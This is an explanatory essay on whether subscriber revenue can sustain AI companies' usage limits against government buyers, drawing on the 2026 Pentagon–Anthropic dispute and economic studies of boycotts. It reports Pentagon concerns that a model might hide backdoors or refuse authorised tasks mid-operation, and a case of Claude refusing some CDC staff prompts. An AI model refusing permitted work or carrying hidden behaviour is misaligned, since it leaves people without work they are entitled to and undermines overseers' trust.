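# Can consumer demand sustain AI safety commitments against pressure from government buyers?

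## What do AI companies promise, and why did one clash with the Pentagon in 2026?

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish promises about what they will and will not do with them. They make most of these promises voluntarily and can usually change them. They also need money, and one of their customers, the US government, sometimes wants things that conflict with the promises. This conflict became public in early 2026, when the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to cut the company off from all federal business and from the defence industry.

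Many people took Anthropic's side, and some became its customers. The dispute therefore raises the older question of whether people who approve of a company's conduct will pay enough, for long enough, to sustain that conduct when a large buyer wants it to stop. The answer depends partly on the kind of promise the company made and partly on who is paying.

### Safety commitments and use commitments

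A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it develops, tests or releases AI models. A well-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The original version described levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond a given level until it had matching security and safeguards. It has rewritten the policy several times since.

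A use commitment is a company's promise that its models will not be used for certain purposes. Anthropic sets out its commitments in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract. The version for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the court's term for using weapons that fire without human involvement.

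That prohibition was only a written term. Anthropic could not technically enforce it on military systems or see what military users typed into Claude. Anthropic could keep a safety commitment by controlling its own laboratory, but keeping this use commitment required the Pentagon to agree to the term and then honour it. A customer who objects to a use commitment has to act before signing, which is roughly what the Pentagon did.

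### Who buys, and how they pay

Consumers use a model through an app or a website. Most pay nothing. The rest pay a flat monthly subscription, which they can cancel at short notice. The standard Claude and ChatGPT plans have cost about $20 a month for years.

Developers are programmers and firms that build their own products on a model. They connect to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and usually pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Businesses buy access for their own staff, typically under a contract that sets a price per employee, a price for usage, or both. Many buy through a cloud provider. The two groups overlap, since a bank may give its employees a chatbot and also build a model into its software.

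Governments negotiate contracts that often cap spending without committing them to spend the full amount. They also buy AI indirectly, through contractors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, used Claude inside Maven Smart System, a digital control platform that the US military deployed in its Iran campaign. Indirect buying gives a government leverage that other customers lack. While a subscriber can only cancel one subscription, the Pentagon can withhold its own spending and also tell thousands of contractors not to use a company's products in their work for it.

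### From a contract to an ultimatum

Anthropic and the US military had a good relationship until late 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The two prohibitions applied throughout this period. The Northern District of California court found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

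The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a new term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

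Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft clauses in a respectful tone from December until early March. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

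Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Hegseth also mentioned invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential, as Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later observed.

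Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and similar users would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

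That last sentence went much further than a refusal to buy. Read literally, it would have made a company such as Microsoft, which works with Anthropic and also sells to the military, choose between the two. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other model suppliers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). The same week, by Anthropic's count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced its own deal for classified military work within hours of the orders.

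The Axios report *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* cites a source who said Michael was still on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted. The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location records, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and his letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". By the evening of 5 March, he was saying publicly that no negotiations were under way. By then, the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and civilian agencies, including the Treasury, had begun dropping Claude in response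 to the president's post.

### Who should decide what a lawful operation may do?

By its own account, the Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having the power to rule on lawful operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Officials told Axios that the military has its own standards and procedures for deciding how to use the tools it buys. They added that the terms "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weaponry" have large grey areas, and that a military cannot work through individual cases with a private company.

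This argument is serious because laws and elected officials constrain the armed forces, however imperfectly, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The worry also had a concrete basis, if Michael's recollection is right. He said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. A commander in a fast-moving operation might not have time for that call.

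Michael raised a further concern about the model itself in a memorandum of 2 March, writing that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. There was one small precedent in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency on a fix, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, made the more general argument that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

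Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its refusals. For autonomous weapons, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer is in a good position to make that kind of claim, but it could stop being true as models improve.

Anthropic wanted a limit on surveillance because it believed that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a clause permitting all lawful uses offers little protection, because the use that worries the company may well be lawful. The reported last-minute offer about data brokers' records fits this concern, although the report comes from one anonymous source. Both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance and still fail to agree because Parnell was speaking of surveillance that is already illegal, while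 Anthropic wanted to limit some that is legal.

Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions. He said the exceptions covered broad areas of use and that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The Pentagon pointed to an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in one such operation. Amodei had told the department before the February orders that the company had no objection to it. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

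If the Pentagon wanted to do neither of the prohibited things, two narrow clauses would have barely constrained it. The counterargument is that accepting them would have conceded the principle that suppliers can set such limits, and the next supplier might have wanted wider ones. That seems a reasonable ground for buying from somebody else, and no one in the litigation denied that the Pentagon may do so. But the lawsuits are about the Pentagon punishing the company that declined to sell on its terms, and the argument is a much weaker ground for that.

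### What the designation bars

A supply-chain-risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security. It bars the supplier's products from specified government work. Hegseth made the finding under two laws, which determine how much of Anthropic's business the government can restrict.

The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, which are used for things like intelligence, command of forces and weapons. The risk, as Congress defined it, is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary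 and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

The second is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers an agency's purchases of information technology, whether or not a national security system is involved. An agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but it may act at once if it finds an urgent national security need, as the Pentagon did. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion and does so directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore had to fight in two courts.

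| Measure | Legal basis | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | No statute cited | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | None for the ban on contractors, as government lawyers later conceded | Any commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic |
| First designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems, whether it supplies them directly or as a subcontractor |
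| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's covered purchases, including contractors' work for the Pentagon |

The two statutes do not restrict most private business. A defence contractor can use Claude to write software for a supermarket chain without violating either designation, but under Hegseth's post it would have had to stop.

### Two courts, two answers

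Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the two posts and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The two decisions left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

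Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it due process by acting without notice. The free-speech ruling depended largely on the government's motive. Lin rejected the government's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had turned down the contract term in silence. Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised it, and nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth complained in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

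Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read that law as concerning covert acts, so a company that argues openly about contract terms is not a saboteur. The technical evidence supported this conclusion. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

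The government was expected to appeal, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026). In practice, the Pentagon did not need to win that appeal to keep Claude out. The designation under section 4713 was still in force when Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

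On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also wrote that overly constrained models could shut down during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim as well, holding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

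The two federal courts reviewed the same few weeks of events and disagreed about why the government acted. Some of the difference comes from the statutes and some from how far each court deferred to the Pentagon, but the courts also disagreed about the technology. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Lin's answer to that worry was that every competing model is also a black box, so it cannot explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Her findings on what Anthropic could do to a model already in use are detailed, and the government offered no evidence against them. The majority's fear about what a company might train into its next model is harder to dismiss, though the Pentagon would still test that model and decide whether to install it.

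Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the 2018 Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, although Michael had tried to provide some in his memorandum. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

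On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit rather than a panel of three. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support.

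Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, while the petition was pending. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers are leaving.

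On 20 November, before the full court had said whether it would take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse based this on the D.C. Circuit's reversal of rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small number to forecast from. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can continue to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

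## When would customers' money hold a company to its promise?

By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic lost one very large customer and gained many small ones. Whether a company benefits from such a trade depends on how much each group pays and for how long. Economists have studied the underlying problem for decades, usually in a simpler setting where a company has one group of buyers and could profit by cheating them.

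### Reputation as collateral

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will deliver the quality it promised if no court can force it to. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality until after they have paid. But buyers talk to each other, so if a company cheats one, all of them know by the next period and stop buying. The managers care only about money and "place no value on honesty per se".

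Klein and Leffler showed that even such well-informed buyers do not keep companies honest under ordinary competition. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest company earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing when those sales disappear. It will therefore sell the cheap version at the higher price for a one-off profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything better than the minimum quality they can check for themselves.

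Customers can hold a company to its promise by paying a price above cost. The premium gives the company a stream of profit that ends if it cheats, and the company keeps its promise as long as that stream is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. If the interest rate per period is r, one period's profit from cheating must be less than (1 + r)/r times one period's profit from honesty, or 21 times at a rate of 5%. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay for good behaviour.

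High profits attract competitors, who cannot undercut the price without making buyers suspicious. Instead, they spend on advertising, shopfronts and other things that act as collateral because they lose their value if customers leave. The promise is also easier to sustain when customers buy often and sales are expected to grow. Both conditions favor a monthly AI subscription, since customers decide every month whether to renew and a growing company has more to lose than its current sales suggest. A company that makes no profit today can still have a reason to keep its promise if it expects profits later.

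Customers' money cannot hold a company to its promise if everyone knows when the company will make its last sale. The company will break its promise in the final period because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers expect this and stop paying the premium in that period, so the company has no reason to keep its promise in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids the problem. AI companies have no known end date, but if a company's leaders thought the next generation of models would decide who wins the whole market, they might care much less about subscriptions after that.

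Customers also have to find out that the company broke its promise. They would probably hear if an AI company dropped a restriction from a government contract, but they might not hear what a military then did with the model on a classified network.

### Leaving, complaining and campaigning

Customers in this model can respond only by leaving. In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which is any attempt to change a company by complaining to it. Exit is easy and reduces revenue, but managers learn little from it about what they did wrong. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may object to a military contract or may no longer need it after finishing a thesis. Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the company loses its best-informed complaints. And if all the companies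 in a market have the same fault, they may just swap unhappy customers. If every AI company accepted all lawful uses, a customer who objected would have no better company to switch to.

Complaining works when the company has a reason to listen. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled complaints as part of a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they want the relationship to continue. They tested the idea on tweets to and about US airlines. Customers tweeted more when punctuality got worse, especially in cities where one airline dominated, and airlines were more likely to answer their more valuable customers. On that evidence, a bank with thousands of Claude licences would be more likely to get an answer than a person paying $20 a month.

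Activists can threaten a company with the exit of many customers and then negotiate on their behalf. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) gave that name to conflicts that the parties settle without relying on law or government. Baron (2001) argued in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* that an activist's power in such a conflict comes from the possibility that the public will join in. The best targets for activists are companies that sell to consumers who can easily switch.

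Shell was one of these. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell UK's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, in the Atlantic off Scotland. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30% in June, and Shell gave up the plan that month, according to *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003). Soon afterwards an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal environmental harm, and Greenpeace apologised for badly overestimating how much oil sludge was on board. Consumers had put real pressure on Shell over a question that few of them could judge.

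The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had less success in the early 1980s with a boycott of the brewer Anheuser-Busch over its business with black Americans. Beer drinkers could switch brands just as easily as motorists, but the company already had a good record on minority employment and publicised it. Baron thinks most boycotts probably fail. He adds that counting failures understates their influence, just as counting vetoes understates a president's influence, because companies change their conduct in advance to avoid becoming targets.

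A public promise can expose a company to more of this kind of pressure. After BP presented itself as the green oil company, activists used that image against its interest in drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, and in 2002 BP withdrew from the group lobbying to open the area. Anthropic's reputation for caution could expose it in the same way, so that it would lose more by giving up a use commitment than a competitor would by never having made one.

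Private politics leaves out the government, which is the main difficulty in applying it to the Pentagon dispute. In the Brent Spar case, public buyers reinforced the boycott. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell petrol from city vehicles, and Germany's economics minister said the ministry would join in. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic's customers were supporting a company against a public buyer.

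### A condition for two buyers

Klein and Leffler's comparison extends to this situation if the temptation is the money a company can earn or keep by giving a government what it wants. The company weighs that money against the consumer business that depends on refusing.

Suppose a refusal brings in R dollars of extra consumer revenue in the first month. This counts only revenue that the company would not otherwise have had, so ordinary growth is excluded. The company keeps a share m as profit after the cost of serving those customers. Each month a share d of the extra revenue remains from the month before, which is its persistence. A discount factor q converts next month's money into today's. The profit is then worth mR in the first month, mR × qd in the second, mR × (qd)² in the third and so on, which adds up to:

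mR / (1 − qd)

The company should also count the backlash it avoids, meaning existing customers who would have left if it had given way. On the other side are the profit it loses from the government and any spillover loss, which is private business that disappears because the government has penalised it. A company that cares only about money holds to its promise if:

value of new support + backlash avoided > lost government profit + spillover loss

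All four terms are in today's money. To use invented numbers, suppose R is $30 million (1.5 million people paying $20 a month), m is 0.5, and q is 0.99, which makes a dollar due in a year worth about 89 cents now. If half the remaining extra revenue disappears every month (d = 0.5), the gain is worth about $30 million. The gain is $138 million at d = 0.9 and $754 million at d = 0.99.

Persistence therefore matters more than the size of the initial rush. A gain one-tenth as large, $3 million a month, would be worth about $75 million at d = 0.99, two and a half times the value of the full $30 million a month at d = 0.5. A week of record sign-ups provides very little evidence of whether the gain will last.

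Now suppose that refusing costs the company $150 million a year in government revenue for three years, at the same margin. The lost profit is worth about $190 million today. To match it, the consumer gain needs a persistence of about 0.93, meaning half of the extra revenue remains after nine to ten months. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this threshold.

| Change to the invented example | Monthly persistence needed | Time until half the gain is gone |
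|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 10 months |
| The government business would have lasted only one year | 0.80 | 3 months |
| Giving way would also have lost $15 million a month from existing consumers, fading at the same rate | 0.89 | 6 months |
| Consumer margin is 0.3, government margin still 0.5 | 0.96 | 18 months |
| Spillover loss of $150 million a year for three years | 0.97 | 23 months |
| The government business would have lasted forever | 0.986 | 4 years |
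| Spillover loss of $450 million a year for three years | 0.99 | Nearly 6 years |

Spillovers could be the largest item because they are not tied to the size of the government contract. In this example, no level of persistence is enough once the yearly loss passes about $1.2 billion, since even customers who never left would be worth only $1.5 billion. This helps explain why Hegseth's post about contractors was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the end of its own Pentagon contract.

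A constant d is a simplification. If casual supporters leave within two months and committed ones stay for years, the early losses will make the gain look less valuable than it is. The company also has to decide before it knows d, and Anthropic had three days to do so.

Customers hold a company to its promise only if they would leave when it broke the promise, so not all the new revenue should count. Some people who discover a product through news about a dispute will stay because they like the product, whatever the company does next. Their money helps the company survive losing government business, but gives it no reason to refuse the next demand.

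The next demand may also come when the company has less to lose. In the break-even case, with d at 0.93, about 65% of the extra revenue is left after six months. If the government then offers the same $150 million a year for another three years, losing every customer who provides that remaining revenue would cost the company $123 million, while the offer is worth $190 million. Unless new supporters have arrived in the meantime, a company that cared only about money would accept this offer in September after refusing the first one in March.

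### Why scattered customers bargain badly

The formula treats consumers as one buyer with a known amount to spend, but each of the 1.5 million subscribers in the example decides alone. *The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) describes two problems that result. People can free-ride, enjoying the result of a boycott without giving anything up for it. They are also small agents, meaning that their own purchases don't matter to the company. According to Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?*, these problems affect most boycotts, and most boycotts fail.

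Some people join boycotts even though a single shopper makes almost no difference. In *Why we Boycott*, Klein, Smith and John (2004) studied a real boycott of a multinational that had closed factories. Consumers who thought the closures were egregious were more likely to join, but only a minority of them did. Wanting to make a difference also predicted who took part.

Free-riding is probably a smaller problem for a buycott (deliberately buying from a company to reward it) when the rewarded product is a close substitute. The standard Claude and ChatGPT plans cost about the same, so a person who switches on principle gives up little. But that person can switch back just as easily when a competitor releases a better model. Easy switching makes R larger and may well make d smaller. An article on the LSE USAPP blog (2018) argued that boycotts suit competitive markets for the same reason, and noted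 that Americans rarely boycott airlines, where they have few choices.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, worked out how much people would have to care about others for a boycott to succeed. In their model, companies pollute unless they pay a fixed cost to become clean. Each consumer puts some weight on other people's welfare, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (valuing a stranger's dollar as much as their own). A boycott lowers the price of the dirty product, so selfish consumers buy more of it. As a result, if a fifth of consumers boycott, fewer than a fifth of companies become clean.

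This weakens the reason to join in the first place. The only equilibrium is one in which nobody boycotts if the harm from pollution, multiplied by the weight that the most caring consumer puts on others' welfare, is less than three-quarters of the cost of becoming clean. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate the threshold with the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution did $350 million of harm and would have cost $19 million to prevent. They do the calculation for investors selling their shares, but the same condition applies to consumers. Nobody acts unless somebody puts a weight of at least 0.04 on the welfare of others, even though preventing the harm is worth 18 times what it costs.

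Shareholder votes work much better in the model. An investor with a small stake in many companies loses almost nothing personally when one of them becomes clean, so a majority who care even slightly about others will vote for it. This does not help at a company where a founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. The paper also suggests that a boycott by workers may be more effective than one by consumers, because highly qualified staff are harder to replace. This seems relevant to AI companies, which compete for a small number of researchers.

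The boycott result does not apply directly to AI. It assumes many identical companies and a price that falls as customers leave, whereas AI has a few large companies and fairly stable subscription prices. Something similar might still happen if a company sold other buyers the computing capacity that departing subscribers no longer used.

A more serious difficulty is that consumers cannot commit themselves. In the model, people who announce a boycott may persuade a company to become clean and then go back to the cheaper dirty product. A company that expects this will ignore the announcement. Anthropic likewise could not enforce a promise from subscribers to keep paying for three years in return for a refusal. Broccardo and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, or when outsiders can check what a buyer does. Their example is Unilever,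 which publicly stopped advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of 2020.

A government has few of these problems. The Pentagon is large enough to know that its decision will affect the supplier, and it can sign a multi-year contract. Unlike consumers, it can also make an explicit conditional offer, as it did in its February ultimatum to Anthropic. So a government contract can influence a company more than the same amount of consumer revenue, because the company knows exactly what it must do to keep the contract.

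A single buyer is in a weak position when good alternatives are scarce. A military that relies on one model faces disruption if it drops the supplier, and the Pentagon gave itself months to do so. OpenAI's readiness to step in presumably made that disruption easier to accept. Large business customers fall between governments and individual consumers. One of them could ask for a contract term that lets it leave if the supplier abandons a use commitment, so that the supplier would face a definite risk of losing that customer instead of a vague risk of backlash.

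### Founders, courts and compulsion

The two-buyer condition relies on Klein and Leffler's assumption that managers care only about money, but founders may also care about the promise itself. In the invented example, leaders willing to give up $50 million for their principles would need half the consumer gain to last for seven months instead of ten. Customers still matter to such leaders because consumer revenue reduces the money lost by keeping the promise. The orders and OpenAI's deal gave people a reason to switch, but Amodei had already refused by then. That timing fits a decision based on values, though Anthropic may also have expected customers' support.

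A company needs money to act on good intentions. Broccardo and colleagues find that under free entry, founders who plan to put other goals ahead of profit cannot raise the money to start, since investors get a better return elsewhere. Established companies have already paid their start-up costs and earn a surplus, which they can spend on behaving well without going out of business. Values can also lead a company to abandon its promise, since some executives will think that supplying the military without restrictions is the right thing to do.

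Courts can change the condition by reducing the cost of a penalty. With a spillover loss of $450 million a year, half the consumer gain would have to last nearly six years. If the company thinks there is an even chance that a judge will lift the spillovers before they do any damage, that period falls to about two years and seven months. Judge Lin's injunction in March gave Anthropic roughly this kind of relief by suspending Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. A company with a weak legal case would need its customers to stay loyal for much longer to take the same position.

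Finally, Klein and Leffler assume that buyers and sellers deal with each other voluntarily, so a company that refuses a buyer loses only the sale. Hegseth, however, threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. If he had done so, consumer revenue could have helped Anthropic pay for a lawsuit, but no amount of it would have let the company keep its promise if the courts had allowed the order.

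## How long do boycotts and supportive buying change sales?

In the invented example above, the company broke even if half of its extra consumer revenue lasted nine to ten months. Economists and marketing researchers have used purchase records to measure how long real boycotts and supportive buying affect sales. The effects lasted from under three weeks to more than two years, though few of the cases involve technology companies and none involves AI.

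Every study has to estimate what a company would have sold without the controversy. Sales also change with seasons, prices, competitors and long-running trends, so comparing sales before and after can show a boycott effect where there was none. Researchers usually address this with a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the change in purchases in a group the controversy affected and subtract the change in a similar group it did not affect. The result is an accurate estimate of the effect only if purchases in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

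### Goya's three weeks

Goya sells beans, seasonings and other Latin food in the United States. In July 2020 its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump during a visit to the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott. *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) measured the net effect on sales, using shopping records from 33,486 households that bought Goya products at least once in 2019 or 2020. The estimate accounts for seasons, holidays, prices and the general rise in sales during the pandemic, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

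Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. It was largest in heavily Republican counties, at 56.4%. In the first two weeks, 16.9% of the people buying Goya had never bought it before. SciTechDaily reported that these new buyers came from heavily Republican areas and did not keep buying the brand.

The Goya boycott was weaker than the buycott but lasted longer. Sales in heavily Democratic counties stayed modestly lower for up to eight weeks. Latino households, Goya's most valuable customers, did not buy less. The boycott also had fewer potential participants, because only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya, whereas any shopper could join the buycott.

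Some of the 22% increase may have had little to do with politics. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, noted that Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. That would help explain why sales at first rose by 9.2% even in heavily Democratic counties. Supporters also raised $300,000 to buy Goya food for charity. Unanue was at the White House to announce a large food donation, which may have pleased Latino customers enough to hide some boycotting. If publicity and charity account for part of the increase, political support added less than 22%, and its effect faded in three weeks.

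### Bud Light's lost third

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light ran a promotional post with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. Liaukonytė told MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the earlier boycotts she had studied followed a single news cycle of two to three weeks. But she warned that Bud Light might be different because drinkers could easily switch to something very similar.

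*Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) tracked Bud Light sales in a panel of 150,000 households and compared them with the same months of 2021 and 2022. Sales were about 28% lower in the first three months of the boycott and 32% lower in the last quarter of 2023. The initial fall was steeper in Republican counties (32%) than in Democratic ones (22%), but the gap narrowed because sales in Democratic counties kept falling. The article attributes the continued fall to shops and distributors giving Bud Light less shelf space. Some people who had never joined the boycott were probably buying less because they no longer saw the beer.

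A second study, *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) by Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, compared Bud Light buyers with other drinkers. Janssen identified 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022. His comparison groups included 5,130 households that bought as much light beer but mostly other brands. The Bud Light households cut their purchases of the brand by 34 to 37%, or about 13 cans a month, and replaced roughly half of that with other beer. They bought no more wine or spirits, so they bought 5.5 to 7.5% less alcohol overall.

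Mittal (2023), a business professor, argued that the Mulvaney post was only a trigger and that a mediocre product, unhappy customers and bad management had caused a decline in Bud Light that had been building for years. A slow loss of appeal does not easily explain why Bud Light drinkers, unlike similar drinkers, cut their purchases by a third within months, though it may help explain why so few of them came back.

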